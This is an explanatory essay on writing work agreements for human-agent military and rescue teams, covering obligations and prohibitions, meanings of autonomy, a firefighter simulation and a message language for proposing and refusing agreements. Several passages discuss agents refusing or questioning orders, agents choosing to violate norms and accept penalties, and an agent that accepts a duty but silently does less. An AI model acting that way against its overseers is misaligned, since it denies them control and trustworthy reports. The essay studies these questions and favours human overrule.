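Suppose UGV 2 detects a target at 10:00:00 and must report it within five seconds. If it has sent nothing by 10:00:04, it has not yet violated the obligation, and a report at that moment would satisfy it permanently. Only at 10:00:05 has the vehicle failed. A prohibition can instead be violated at any time while it applies. If UAV 3 is prohibited from flying over a village from 06:00 to 18:00 and crosses the village's edge at 11:20, it violates the prohibition immediately, and nothing it does later that day can undo the violation. If it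 stays away, the prohibition is not satisfied until 18:00.

A debtor can never violate an obligation without a deadline, since there is always time left to comply, and can never finally satisfy a prohibition without an end. The missing deadline is the more serious fault, because a vehicle with an open-ended duty to report can postpone its report forever, whereas it violates an open-ended ban the first time it does what the ban forbids.

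Singh's later paper sets out how to classify a norm when it ends, and Singh (2024), in *Social Computing and Decentralized AI*, repeats the scheme in his course slides. For commitments and prohibitions it gives these results:

| Antecedent | Consequent | Commitment | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | Neither satisfied nor violated | Neither satisfied nor violated |
| False | True | Satisfied | Neither satisfied nor violated |
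| True | False | Violated | Satisfied |
| True | True | Satisfied | Violated |

Once the antecedent is true, the two types have opposite results. The second row suits Singh's example of a researcher who must return a borrowed instrument within an hour of a request, because returning it before anyone asks is surely good enough. It suits alarms much less well, because a vehicle that raised an alert without detecting anything would satisfy its notification duty. The author of the rule can prevent this by making the consequent an alert about a particular detection, so that a false alarm doesn't satisfy it.

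A prohibition needs similarly careful wording, because the scheme checks what is true when the rule ends. If the forbidden condition is "UAV 3 is over the village", and the drone crosses the village at noon and lands at one, it would pass the check at six. "UAV 3 has entered the village zone" stays true after the drone leaves, so the check would detect the crossing.

### Two rules written out in full

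Van Diggelen and colleagues state the notification duty and the no-fly rule in one line each. The records below expand them into a form a team could check. The values are invented, and a real team would choose its own.

| Part | Notification duty | No-fly rule |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Obligation | Prohibition |
| Debtor | UGV 2 | UAV 3 |
| Creditor | The soldier searching the house with UGV 2 | The base commander |
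| Context group | The platoon, whose leader settles disputes | The battalion, whose operations officer settles disputes |
| Antecedent | UGV 2's software puts the probability that a person is armed or hiding at 20% or more, and UGV 2 has not yet reported that person | UAV 3 is in the air |
| Consequent | The soldier's headset confirms receipt of an alert with that person's position and the estimated probability | UAV 3 enters the zone between four listed map coordinates, at any altitude |
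| Deadline | 5 seconds after the antecedent comes true | None, because the ban covers every moment of its lifespan |
| Lifespan | From the order to enter the house until the soldier declares it clear | 06:00 to 18:00 today |
| Acceptance | UGV 2 and the soldier, at 05:40 | UAV 3 and the commander, at 05:30 |
| What satisfies it | A receipt within 5 seconds | No recorded position inside the zone by 18:00 |
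| What violates it | No receipt after 5 seconds | The first recorded position inside the zone |

The notification duty is a template that creates a separate duty, with its own deadline, for each new person who meets the condition. If UGV 2 detects one person at 10:00:00 and another at 10:00:03, it must report the first by 10:00:05 and the second by 10:00:08. The words "has not yet reported" keep the vehicle from sending another alert each time its camera processes a new image of the same person.

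The phrase "potentially hostile" in the original example gives the vehicle almost no guidance. The record replaces it with a probability threshold and two things that a camera might detect. Suppose the vehicle sees five people and estimates their respective probabilities of being armed or hiding at 5%, 15%, 25%, 60% and 90%. It must report three of them if the threshold is 20%, but only two if it is 50%. If any chance of being armed or hiding makes a person potentially hostile, the vehicle must report all five, and the soldier will soon stop listening. The right threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a gunman than to interrupt the soldier needlessly, which the soldier can judge better than the vehicle's developer.

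An agreement that names a village without defining its boundary can cause a similar dispute. The commander may mean the whole settlement, including the farm at the end of the road, while the drone's map marks only the densely built centre. Defining the zone by four coordinates settles the question, but they should lie some distance outside the last house. A drone that flies at 15 metres per second and records its position once a second can cross up to 15 metres of a corner of the zone without recording a position inside it, and satellite positioning adds further error. A 50-metre margin keeps such a shortcut from passing over a house.

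A condition that the agent cannot observe is harder to repair. A soldier might reasonably ask for routine messages only when he isn't busy, but a robot cannot directly observe how busy he is. The TRADR team faced this problem when it wanted its robots to time their notifications to people's mental workload. Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues report that a human observer judged the workload during the exercise and entered it into the database in real time. This is a good way to try out a rule, but few rescue teams could spare a person for it. A deployed team would have to choose a cruder condition that the robot can detect, such as whether the soldier is talking on the radio or has pressed a mute button.

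The choice of the verb "detects" also matters. If the antecedent were "an armed person is in the house", UGV 2 would violate its obligation whenever it missed someone, even though it could not have known that the obligation was active. The version with "detects" is the only one the vehicle can act on, but the vehicle can comply with it while barely searching. It is probably better to keep "detects" and add a second obligation, such as scanning every room from two positions before leaving it.

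Requiring that the alert be received puts the risk of a radio failure on the debtor, UGV 2, which violates the rule if the headset is broken, even if it sent the alert at once. A team could instead make sending the alert the consequent, but then the soldier could no longer draw conclusions from silence. A strict condition protects the soldier better, provided the platoon leader can excuse violations that the vehicle could not have prevented.

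### "Beep" or "warn"

After filling in every field, whoever writes a rule must still choose how specific the required action should be. The beeping rule in the 2010 paper by van Diggelen and colleagues illustrates this choice. In KAoS, a developer first defines "robot", "beep" and "move" in an ontology, a shared vocabulary that software can process. The policy then obliges a robot to start beeping before it starts moving, so the deadline is an event instead of a clock time.

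The developer could get the same beep by writing it into the robot's program, but people unfamiliar with the code won't find it there, and nobody can add it without access to the source. The developer could also redefine "move" in the vocabulary as a beep followed by a physical movement. Van Diggelen and colleagues advise against this because it changes the accepted meaning of an ordinary word. They prefer a separate policy, which anyone using the system can read and edit.

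They then change the rule to "robots must warn before they move". The vocabulary lists beeping and flashing lights as ways to warn, and each robot picks one according to its capabilities and preferences. A robot can now comply even if it has no loudspeaker, works in a noisy factory where nobody would hear a beep, or is on a night patrol where a beep might give away the soldiers' position.

This flexibility comes from what the paper calls counts-as rules, which have the form "*X* counts as *Y* in context *C*". An agent that must do *Y* complies if, before the deadline, it does any *X* that counts as *Y*. It may also have another agent perform the action. This is often harmless, but a beep from a robot at the far end of the corridor would not alert a person standing next to the robot that is about to move. If the position or identity of the performer matters, the consequent has to include it.

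A more abstract rule also takes more work to check and makes the agent harder to predict. An inspector can check the rule "beep" by searching a sound recording, but checking the rule "warn" requires a list of accepted warnings and the context in which each one counts. Under "warn", a bystander has to recognize every signal on that list instead of listening for one sound, and may mistake a flashing light for a sign of low battery.

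A duty such as "ensure safety" is at the broad end of the scale. Van Diggelen and colleagues note that probably no single agent can perform it directly, because somebody first has to turn it into a plan. In their example from a simulated Mars mission, an astronaut's spacesuit fails, and bringing him to the habitat and nursing him counts as ensuring safety. A duty this broad leaves almost every decision to the agents, but a teammate can predict very little from it.

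For a robot that works beside people, "warn" with a short list of accepted signals is usually a sensible compromise. The rule can limit the choice further where it matters, for example by requiring a light whenever the person nearby wears ear protection. But that condition is only useful if the robot can recognize ear protection.

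## Testing whether the rules leave the agent its internal autonomy

Once a team has written its rules, it can test the claim that they direct an agent "without compromising the agent's autonomy". The result depends on what autonomy means. Van Diggelen and colleagues equate it with the internal autonomy requirement, citing the doctoral thesis of the computer scientist Virginia Dignum and a chapter that Bob van der Vecht, also a co-author of their paper, wrote with three colleagues. Dignum's requirement concerns how an organization writes its rules, whereas van der Vecht's chapter is about who influences an agent's decisions, so a rule can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

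### The two autonomy requirements

Internal autonomy is one of two requirements that Dignum and colleagues set for any model of an organization that agents can join. The model must represent the organization's interaction and structure "independently from the internal design" of the agents. For example, a library's rule that readers must return books within three weeks applies to fast and slow readers alike, and the librarian doesn't need to know how anyone reads.

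Under the collaboration autonomy requirement, the model must specify activity and interaction "without completely fixing the interaction structures in advance". A restaurant meets this requirement if waiters must take an order before the kitchen starts cooking but can talk to the guests as they like, while a call centre that scripts every sentence does not.

Both requirements reflect the limits of what the designer of an open organization can know and control. In the technical-report version of the paper, Dignum and colleagues explain that other people develop the agents independently of the organization. The designer therefore doesn't know the agents' internal architecture and can't directly control or guide it. Researchers had usually described coordination in terms of individual agents' actions and mental states, but a rule about an agent's "intentions" is useless if a newcomer's software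 doesn't represent intentions. The designer also can't know in advance how many agents will join or how they will behave, so a complete script for their interactions would soon fail.

Dignum and colleagues had another reason for the second requirement. They were designing support for knowledge sharing in companies, where people often solve problems in ways the official process doesn't anticipate. A system that allowed only the official steps would lose these informal solutions, which they regard as a company's real assets.

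Their own model, OperA, describes the organization separately from its members. The organizational part contains roles, norms and landmarks, which are points that an activity must reach. Separate contracts record how each agent will fill its role. Different sets of agents can therefore join the same organization and achieve its objectives in different ways, and the designer can ignore each agent's reasons for joining. But agents from independent developers must be able to reason about the organization's structure to act within it, as Jensen, Dignum and Villadsen (2016) point out in *A Framework for Organization-Aware Agents*.

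A system can meet the first requirement without meeting the second. ISLANDER, a formalism used to build an electronic auction house, lets outside agents take part. But software "governors" hold each agent to the exact steps of its role, and agents can interact only in ways the protocol lists. Dignum and colleagues treat this as a limitation. It is probably an advantage in an auction, where bidders want everyone to follow the same procedure, but it would be a serious weakness for a soldier and a robot in an unfamiliar house.

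### Three meanings of autonomy

People who discuss rules for agents use "autonomy" for at least three things, which need separate names.

A rule is design-independent if it works regardless of how the agent is built internally. The internal autonomy requirement protects this property, which belongs to the rule and not to the agent.

An agent has self-control when it controls both its internal state and its behaviour. *A Dynamic Coordination Mechanism Using Adjustable Autonomy* (Van der Vecht, Dignum and colleagues, 2007) takes this definition from the computer scientist Nicholas Jennings. An agent with self-control determines its own beliefs and decides what to do.

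Freedom of action is the range of actions that the rules leave open. A prisoner in a cell has very little of it but keeps his self-control, since he still makes his own decisions. A puppet on an empty stage could move anywhere, but it has no self-control because somebody else decides its movements.

### Could a different agent follow the same rule?

A team can test a rule for design independence by imagining that an agent from another manufacturer has to follow it. The ban on entering a zone between four map coordinates passes, because any drone that knows its position can follow it. If the rule instead required UAV 3 to assign a high cost to the village in its route planner, a replacement that plans without such costs couldn't follow it, even if it never went near the village.

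*Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022) describes roles, tasks and similar concepts as linking an organization's structure to the "externally observable behaviour of its agents". This suggests that it is useful to write rules about things an observer could record, such as positions, messages and times.

The notification duty is harder to write this way. The earlier version relies on UGV 2's own estimate that a person is at least 20% likely to be armed or hiding. A vehicle whose software produces only the labels "hostile" and "harmless" has no such estimate. Even a vehicle that produces probabilities may be badly calibrated, so that half the people it rates at 20% turn out to be armed or hiding. The same rule would then protect the soldier much less.

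The team could replace the threshold with a performance standard. For example, the vehicle might have to report at least 95 of 100 armed people in staged searches, each within five seconds. The team could test any make of vehicle this way. But during a real search, the vehicle can't determine from the standard whether it must report the person in front of it. A sensible team would use the standard to choose a vehicle and set its threshold, and revisit the threshold whenever it changes the vehicle or its software.

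Design independence is valuable because rules can then outlast the agents they govern. An office that replaces one language model with another can keep the rule that its assistant never makes a payment without the user's approval. In this sense of autonomy, the claim of "no compromise" is correct for any rule that doesn't refer to the agent's internals. The developer may still have to change the agent's code so that it can follow the rule.

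### Who makes the decision?

An agent can take instructions and still keep its self-control. According to *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026), a user may set an autonomous agent's overall goal and a platform may send it signals, as long as the agent remains the main decision-maker. The paper contrasts such agents with trading programs on financial exchanges, which carry out strategies that firms have chosen. By this standard, UAV 3 keeps its self-control under the no-fly rule, because it takes the ban into account and then works out its own route.

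The agent may also be able to break the rule. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (2018) discusses how autonomous an agent can be within a system of norms, and reports general agreement that agents in open systems could decide to violate a norm if they would be better off accepting the penalty. A penalty therefore leaves the final decision with the agent, while a mechanism that makes violation impossible removes it. The villagers would probably prefer the mechanism, and a commander could reasonably agree with them. The agent's self-control is worth protecting where its judgement is useful, but that doesn't justify letting a drone decide whether to obey a ban.

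Some rules reduce self-control by determining what the agent believes. Van der Vecht and colleagues argue that an agent that doesn't control its own beliefs can hardly count as autonomous. If UGV 2 must classify as hostile anyone whom the soldier calls hostile, the soldier's opinion replaces the vehicle's own assessment, and the team loses an independent second view. If UGV 2 must instead keep 20 metres away from anyone whom the soldier calls hostile, it behaves cautiously but can still report that the person seems to be carrying a broom rather than a weapon.

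The paper *Autonomy: A Nice Idea in Theory* defines autonomy more strictly, reserving the term "autonomous" for agents that generate their own goals from motivations. By definition, nobody can control this kind of autonomy from outside, although a designer can build in motivations that guide the agent. Under this definition, UAV 3 has no autonomy for a work agreement to compromise, because the drone gets its goals from the base commander. The definition is consistent, but it doesn't help a team choose between two rules for the same drone.

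### How many options remain?

A small invented example shows how to measure freedom of action. A drone starts at the south-west corner of a district that is four blocks wide and four blocks long. It has to reach the north-east corner by flying along the streets, and it may move only east or north. Every route therefore consists of eight moves, four of them east and four north. The number of routes is the number of ways to choose which four of the eight moves go east:

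8! / (4! × 4!) = 70.

The central crossing is two blocks east and two blocks north of the start. The drone can reach it in 4! / (2! × 2!) = 6 ways and continue to its destination in 6 ways, so 6 × 6 = 36 routes pass through it.

| Rule | Routes left | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 70 | All routes are open |
| The drone must not use the central crossing | 34 | 70 − 36 |
| The drone must use the central crossing | 36 | 6 × 6 |
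| The drone must notify the commander when it arrives | 70 | The rule doesn't restrict the route |
| The drone must follow one fully specified route | 1 | Only that route complies |
| The drone must not use the central crossing and must use it | 0 | No route does both |

The ban and the requirement leave almost the same number of routes, so a rule's type is little guide to how restrictive it is. Its location can matter far more. Only one route passes through the north-west corner of the district, so banning that corner leaves 69 routes, while requiring the drone to visit it leaves one. Requiring the central crossing works much like a landmark in OperA, since the drone has to reach a certain point but chooses its own route to and from it.

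The duty to notify removes options even though it doesn't affect the route. Without it, the drone could fly any of the 70 routes and then either report its arrival or stay silent, which makes 140 combinations. With it, only the 70 combinations that include a report comply. The restriction is very mild if reporting has no drawbacks, but serious if the radio signal reveals the drone's position.

Several moderate rules can together restrict an agent severely. Two more crossings, one a block west and a block north of the centre and the other a block east and a block south, lie on 16 routes each, so a ban on either one alone leaves 54. No route passes through more than one of the three crossings, so banning all three leaves 70 − 36 − 16 − 16 = 2 routes, which run along the outer edge of the district. Someone who approved the three bans on different days might not notice that the drone had almost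 no choice of route left.

The count also doesn't measure how good the remaining options are. If both edge routes pass a known sniper, neither of the drone's two permitted routes is safe. The ban on the central crossing has no practical effect if the drone would have avoided the crossing anyway. A team with a simulator can therefore learn more by comparing the agent's results with and without a rule than by counting alone.

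A team should not simply maximize the number of options the rules leave an agent. A helicopter pilot can plan around a drone with one possible route much more easily than around one with 70. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* cites a similar finding from research on human organizations, where tighter control standardizes behaviour and greater autonomy encourages local adaptation and problem solving. The paper predicts that AI agents with more autonomy will be better both at developing new strategies and at deviating from their designers' intended norms.

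### Can both statements about autonomy be true?

In 2010, van Diggelen and colleagues wrote that collaboration almost always reduces autonomy. This is compatible with the 2019 claim of "no compromise" if that claim refers to the internal autonomy requirement, which is about design independence. The 2010 paper uses a definition close to Jennings's, which also covers the loss of permitted actions. For example, drones of any design can follow the ban on the central crossing, but every drone that follows it gives up 36 routes.

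In *Autonomous Agents in Multiagent Organizations*, Premm and Kirn (2017) agree with the 2010 paper on this point, writing that organizations require agents to apply outside rules that restrict their autonomy. The 2010 paper doesn't present this loss as a defect, since team members willingly give up some autonomy to achieve something together.

The word "almost" in the 2010 statement is justified. A rule doesn't reduce an agent's options if it forbids only what the agent could never do, such as flying west in the example. Someone else's promise can even give the agent more options. Suppose helicopters use the central crossing, so the drone avoids it and has 34 routes. If the pilots agree to stay above 300 metres, the drone can use all 70 again. The pilots have given up some of their own freedom, so a reviewer who looks at only one member's agreements will misjudge the effect on the team.

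On this reading, the claim of "no compromise" holds, but it is much weaker than it sounds. The order to fly one fully specified route is also independent of the drone's design, because any drone that can navigate can carry it out. A rule can therefore meet the internal autonomy requirement and still leave the drone no choice of route. The collaboration autonomy requirement adds only modest protection, because it concerns interaction among agents and excludes only rules that fix that interaction completely.

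It is a separate question whether a restriction compromises the debtor's autonomy if the debtor freely accepted it. A more accurate version of the 2019 claim would be that work agreements can direct an agent without depending on its internal design. The particular rules determine how much the agent may still decide.

### A model in which the agent controls its influences

Van der Vecht and colleagues grade an agent's autonomy by how far other agents intervene in its decisions, which offers a way to describe what happens to its self-control when it receives orders. *Influence-based autonomy levels in agent Decision-making* (2007) also takes this approach. An agent has adjustable autonomy if it can itself vary how much other agents influence its decisions. Other researchers had graded autonomy by the kind of decision an agent may make. Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguished agents that decide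 only how to execute a task, agents that may also plan it, and agents that may find their own goals. Verhagen added agents that may formulate their own norms.

The agent reasons in two phases. In the first, event processing, it handles its observations and incoming messages and determines which of them can influence its decisions. In the second, it chooses an action using only the beliefs prepared in the first phase, so a message it didn't admit then has no effect on what it does.

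Each event-processing rule has a condition, which the agent compares with its beliefs, and an instruction to carry out if the condition holds. The agents in their simulation are firefighters, and their rules come down to this:

1. Believe everything you observe.
2. If a superior sends a request, accept it as a command.
3. If you have a command, select the fire it names and calculate the distance to it.
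4. If you have no command but see a fire, select that fire.

In the second phase, a firefighter that has selected a fire moves towards it or, if close enough, extinguishes it. A firefighter that hasn't selected one waits. The developer can change how independent the firefighters are by editing the event-processing rules, without changing the part that fights fires. For instance, van der Vecht and colleagues describe a possible rule that makes an agent ignore all messages when it believes it is in danger.

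Work agreements could enter such an agent through the first phase. In a later chapter, *Autonomous Agents Adopting Organizational Rules*, van der Vecht, Dignum and Meyer show how to translate an organization's norms into event-processing rules. For example, a duty to answer the base commander might become a rule that admits the commander's messages even when the drone is ignoring everyone else's.

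A reviewer can use the model to see where an outside influence takes effect, but the model doesn't guarantee that the agent has much control. A developer usually writes the event-processing rules and so decides in advance when the agent will listen to others. An agent whose only message rule is "accept every command" processes each command by its own rule, but it always obeys. Van der Vecht and colleagues classify their fully obedient firefighters as having no decision-making autonomy and state that such agents don't meet Jennings's definition.

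### What the firefighter simulation tested

Van der Vecht and colleagues used the simulation to test whether agents do better with fixed or adjustable autonomy. It contained one software coordinator and four software firefighters, who started at evenly spaced positions. The coordinator normally saw the whole world and told each firefighter which fire to extinguish, while the firefighters saw only their own surroundings.

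The researchers compared three versions of the firefighters. Obedient firefighters acted only on the coordinator's orders. Independent ones ignored the coordinator and acted only on what they saw. Adjustable ones followed the four rules above. Each version faced three scenarios, and the score was the number of time steps until every fire was out, so a lower score is better.

| Scenario | Full obedience | Full independence | Adjustable autonomy |
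|---|---|---|---|
| A: four fires, evenly spread | 38.7 | 36.8 | 37.0 |
| B: evenly spread fires, but the coordinator sees only half the world at a time | 66.6 | 36.8 | 37.1 |
| C: unevenly spread fires, so some firefighters see none and others see several | 69.8 | 93.8 | 70.2 |

In scenario A, the three versions did about equally well. In scenario B, the obedient firefighters took 81% longer than the independent ones because the coordinator lacked information that the firefighters could see for themselves. In scenario C, the independent firefighters took 34% longer than the obedient ones because those that saw no fire stood idle when a coordinator could have sent them to help. The adjustable firefighters finished within half a time step of the faster of the two fixed versions in every scenario.

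This is good evidence that neither complete obedience nor complete independence suits every situation. Across the three scenarios, the times add up to 175.1 time steps with obedient firefighters, 167.4 with independent ones and 144.3 with adjustable ones. The chapter doesn't report how much the times varied between runs, but the differences in scenarios B and C are large enough that a change of a time step or two wouldn't alter the general conclusion.

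The experiment shows less about disobedience than its design might suggest. Van der Vecht and colleagues write that the adjustable firefighters sometimes disobeyed, but also that their rules made them follow commands and use their own observations only when they had no commands. The advantage in scenario B therefore probably arose because the firefighters whom the half-blind coordinator left without orders went to the fires they could see instead of waiting. The result supports giving agents a sensible default when nobody directs them, which would also suit the mine-hunting vehicles that lose contact under water.

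Refusing a bad order is a different ability, which the simulation didn't test. If the coordinator, working from old information, ordered a firefighter to leave a blaze beside it and cross the map to a fire that others had already put out, the firefighter would go under the four rules. A test of this ability would include such orders and count both how often the firefighter obeyed an order it had good reason to refuse and how often it refused a sound one. Counting only the first kind of error would favour an agent that refuses every order, as the independent firefighter does, and that firefighter took 93.8 time steps in scenario C.

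More recent work treats refusal as part of an agent's design. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) notes that most research on cooperative agents assumes they should do their best to follow instructions. It proposes a scale of autonomy, from pure obedience to agents that can generate and revise their own goals, and identifies the levels of disobedience that go with it. A team with work agreements therefore has to decide in advance which orders and rules an agent may question, and on what evidence. A drone needs only a reliable battery gauge to decline an order because its battery is low, but it needs much better judgement to decline an order because it seems unwise, and the team needs some way to check that judgement before relying on it.

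### Questions for reviewing a set of rules

Someone who has to approve a proposed set of rules should examine the set as a whole, together with the agent that will follow it, and ask:

1. Could an agent from another manufacturer follow every rule as written? If a rule mentions a planner setting, a confidence score or a particular model's instructions, the author should reword it or mark it for review whenever the agent changes.
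2. Could an observer who sees only the agent's movements and messages tell whether it complied? If not, the team will depend on the agent's own account.
3. Does any rule dictate what the agent must believe? An email assistant that must accept every message from the manager's address as genuine can't warn anyone about a forged one.
4. What may the agent still do when all the rules apply at once? Real tasks seldom allow an exact count, but a team can run the agent's planner on a few hundred typical situations and record how often it finds no permitted plan, or only one.
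5. Are the permitted plans any good? The same runs can show how much time, battery power or risk the rules add.
6. What does the agent do when no instruction arrives? Waiting is safe for an assistant with an unsent email and dangerous for a drone with a failing battery.
7. What does it do when an instruction conflicts with what it can see? The team should try this with bad orders and also with sound orders that look odd from the agent's position.
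8. Does a teammate need the agent to have fewer options? If a helicopter has to cross the district at noon, its pilot may reasonably object to a set of rules that leaves the drone 34 routes.

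## Proposing, accepting, refusing and cancelling an agreement

In the scheme of van Diggelen and colleagues, one team member proposes a rule, and it takes effect only if the prospective debtor accepts, so a reviewer's approval alone does not yet bind the agent. Team members propose and accept rules in the Human-Agent Team Communication Language (HATCL), which the researchers based on an older language for messages between software agents.

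### Ten kinds of message

Every HATCL message has a sender, a receiver, some content and a field called the performative, which states what the sender is trying to do. There are ten performatives:

| Performative | What the sender does |
|---|---|
| Inform | Gives another actor information |
| Query | Asks another actor for information |
| Subscribe | Asks for updates on a topic |
| Request | Asks another actor to perform a task |
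| Propose | Proposes a work agreement |
| Accept | Accepts a proposed agreement |
| Reject | Turns a proposed agreement down |
| Understood | Confirms that an Inform message arrived and made sense |
| Not understood | Confirms that an Inform message arrived but did not make sense |
| Cancel | Ends an existing agreement |

HATCL doesn't prescribe how a message looks or sounds. In the drone prototype, the base commander can speak, type or touch a screen, and an on-screen avatar that represents the swarm can set up agreements with the drones.

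### The life of one agreement

Take the duty from the earlier record, under which UGV 2 must alert a soldier to anyone who may be armed or hiding. With invented events, its life could run like this:

| Time | Event | State of the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 05:36 | The soldier proposes the duty with a deadline of two seconds | Proposed |
| 05:37 | UGV 2 rejects it and informs the soldier that its image analysis can take three seconds | Rejected |
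| 05:39 | The soldier proposes five seconds instead | Proposed |
| 05:40 | UGV 2 accepts | Accepted, but not active |
| 10:00:00 | UGV 2 detects a person who meets the condition | Active |
| 10:00:03 | The soldier's headset confirms the alert | Satisfied for this person |
| 10:04:00 | UGV 2 detects somebody else | Active |
| 10:04:05 | The headset has confirmed nothing | Violated for this person |
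| 10:15 | The soldier cancels the duty because friendly troops are about to fill the house | Cancelled |

Without the rejection at 05:37, the soldier would have entered the house counting on a two-second warning that the vehicle could not give.

The acceptance at 05:40 does not confirm that UGV 2 interpreted the proposal correctly. HATCL has no separate message for this, because "Understood" answers only Inform messages. As Shively, Lachter and colleagues explain in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, pilots learn to repeat a message back to its sender, and some airlines teach that communication has not happened until the receiver has given feedback. UGV 2 could similarly add a restatement to its acceptance, in the terms its software will use: alert at 20% or more, within five seconds, until the soldier declares the house clear.

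### Why a request counts as an agreement

Van Diggelen and colleagues see a single-purpose agreement in every request, with the same parts as a standing agreement. In the order to fly back to the command post, the drone is the debtor, the commander is the creditor, and the drone owes a landing at the post. The antecedent is that the message has arrived, so the duty becomes active as soon as the drone accepts it. UGV 2, in contrast, accepted its duty more than four hours before it owed anything.

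Questions work the same way. In the researchers' example, an actor who accepts a message must immediately send information of a certain type to the actor who asked. They label this message "inform", but the duty they describe is the one a query would create. A subscription would then create a new duty each time there is news on the topic.

If a request is a kind of proposal, the agent that receives it may refuse. This distinguishes agents from objects, and Van Diggelen and colleagues quote a slogan from Jennings and colleagues about the difference: "Objects do it for free, agents do it for money." An object is an ordinary program component that runs whenever another part of the program calls it.

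### When the commander orders a drone home

A soft directive is an instruction that the receiver may question. The three situations mentioned at the start, in which a drone has a reason not to fly straight back, call for different answers.

Suppose the commander asks the drone to return to the command post, twelve minutes away, when it has seven minutes of charge left. The drone should reject the request and explain why, instead of trying and failing. Insisting would not help, because the drone cannot make the trip. Its answer should include both times so that the commander can act on them, for example by sending a vehicle to a field five minutes away where the drone can land.

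Hostile fire along the route is a harder case, because the drone could obey. Van Diggelen and colleagues want it to propose a better alternative if it can. It might reject the direct flight and propose a northern route that takes nine minutes longer. But the commander may know that the shooting has stopped, or may need the drone's camera so badly that losing the drone is an acceptable risk. The commander should be able to hear the objection and still insist, because the drone has better information about the route but not about the consequences of a delay. The team also has to settle what the drone does while it waits for an answer. A commander under attack may not reply for several minutes, and a drone that circles within range of the guns until then is still exposed to the danger it wanted to avoid.

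In the remaining case, the drone is still on its way to photograph an area when the order to return arrives. Whether it should finish depends mostly on how long the photograph will take. If the delay is one minute, the drone could reasonably take the picture and tell the commander its new arrival time. If the delay is twenty minutes, the drone should ask which order matters more. HATCL has no message for "yes, but later", so the drone would have to reject the request and propose an amended one.

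A drone that raised every small difficulty would be exhausting to command. Shively and colleagues suggest an agreement that could limit the automation's proposals to cases where the difference in cost or risk passes some threshold, or let it make small deviations without asking. For the drone, the threshold might be a delay of two minutes.

### What people thought of an AI pilot that could refuse

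Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Mission Collaboration with Autonomous Pilots*, tested an AI pilot that could refuse requests. Their 27 participants played an analyst aboard a simulated aircraft off San Diego, looking for enemy ships among fishing boats and freighters while the AI flew. Each participant tried four versions of the pilot at two levels of workload. One version always flew to the points the analyst chose. Another could accept or deny those points but gave no reasons.

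Participants disliked the refusing pilot and the lack of explanation. Their clear favourite was a version that suggested ways around enemy weapons and, if the analyst gave no instructions, avoided the weapons by itself. They liked keeping full authority over navigation while getting help with the danger.

The unpopular pilot refused without giving reasons, and no version in the study refused and explained, so the result doesn't establish that people don't want agents to refuse. The analyst also shared authority over the route with the pilot but remained solely responsible for keeping the aircraft away from enemy weapons, and anyone would resent being answerable for a route that somebody else can veto. Agbeyibor and colleagues caution that their design limits comparisons between the versions. Still, the result is a good reason never to send a Reject without an explanation.

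### Is acceptance voluntary?

Van Diggelen and colleagues call the acceptance of a work agreement "completely voluntary", which is an odd description for a drone, because somebody wrote the code that decides which proposals it accepts. If that code accepts everything from the commander, the drone will never send the language's Reject message. The researchers' development software also lets an engineer configure a set of "fixed working agreements", which presumably leaves the drone nothing to decide.

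The makers of language models have looser control over what a model accepts. They shape it through training and instructions, but can't list in advance every proposal the model will refuse. Its refusals are therefore harder to predict, but that alone doesn't make them voluntary.

So the word can't mean what it does between people, where someone with their own interests takes on a burden they could have declined. If the maker has settled the agent's answer beforehand, the agent's consent adds nothing to the maker's decision, and the drone loses the same options as it would under an imposed rule. That would weaken one defence of the claim about autonomy, which was that a restriction doesn't reduce an agent's autonomy if the agent consents to it.

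The Reject message can still be useful even if the agent isn't freely giving or withholding consent, because a refusal can carry information. A bank clerk who turns down a loan under the bank's criteria isn't choosing freely either, but the applicant still learns something because the answer depends on their finances. The commander can likewise learn from a drone's refusal that its battery is flat or that the order conflicts with another, even though a programmer wrote the rule that produced the refusal.

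Acceptances also become more informative when agents can refuse. Suppose a commander orders drones home 100 times, and in eight of these cases the drone can't make it. If the drones accept every order, 8% of the accepted orders fail. If a battery check leads them to refuse six of the eight impossible flights and three of the 92 possible ones, they accept 91 orders, of which two fail, so the failure rate falls to about 2%. Three of the nine refusals are needless, but the commander can overrule them if the drone has given its reasons.

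For a team, "voluntary" can usefully mean that the agent's answer depends on facts about its own situation. The team can easily test this by sending the agent the same proposal with a full battery and with an empty one, or with and without a conflicting order. If the agent accepts every time, its acceptance is a formality and the team should treat the rule as imposed. An agent that accepts and then does less than it promised without saying so is worse than either, because the commander stops looking for another way to get the job done.

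### Which rules to impose and which to negotiate

Negotiation is worthwhile when the debtor may have information that the rule's author lacks. UGV 2 had information about how long its image analysis took, so it made sense to let it refuse a two-second deadline. But the commander should impose the ban on flying over the village rather than negotiate it, because the drone is unlikely to have information that would justify rejecting it, and the villagers, who have most at stake, aren't party to the agreement.

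A debtor can usually comply with a prohibition. A drone, for example, can keep out of a zone by staying on the ground. An obligation can demand more than the debtor is able to do, so refusals for lack of ability mostly concern obligations, and prohibitions are the better candidates for imposing. An agent still needs a way to report trouble with an imposed rule. A drone whose positioning system has failed can't tell whether it is over the village, and the commander needs to know this even if the drone had no right to refuse the ban.

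Many teams will want both kinds of rule in layers. The essay *Behavioral Contracts for Human-Autonomy Teaming* points to Anthropic's specification for its models, which separates absolute prohibitions from defaults that businesses and users can adjust within limits. For *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 users of an agent that Google researchers had placed in the chats and documents of more than 20 teams at a large technology company. One user wanted a code of conduct for agents, like the one for employees, that bans some behaviour everywhere and lets each team adapt the rest.

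### Settling the division of work beforehand

Even a short negotiation may take too long once something has gone wrong. Gutzwiller, Espinosa and colleagues (2017), in *A Design Pattern for Working Agreements in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, turned agreements made in advance into a design pattern, a reusable description of a common problem and its solution. According to *Behavioral Contracts for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, the pattern defines how people and automation divide the tasks, at which points a task passes from one to the other, and when a person may override the automation. For the surveillance drones, a team might fill it in like this:

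| Part of the pattern | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Division of tasks | The drones search and track. The commander decides whether a contact is hostile. |
| Transition points | When an unknown contact comes within 500 metres, the drone asks the commander to classify it. If no answer comes within 30 seconds, the drone calls the deputy and keeps tracking. |
| Manual override | The commander can take over a drone's camera or route at any time by pressing a button. |

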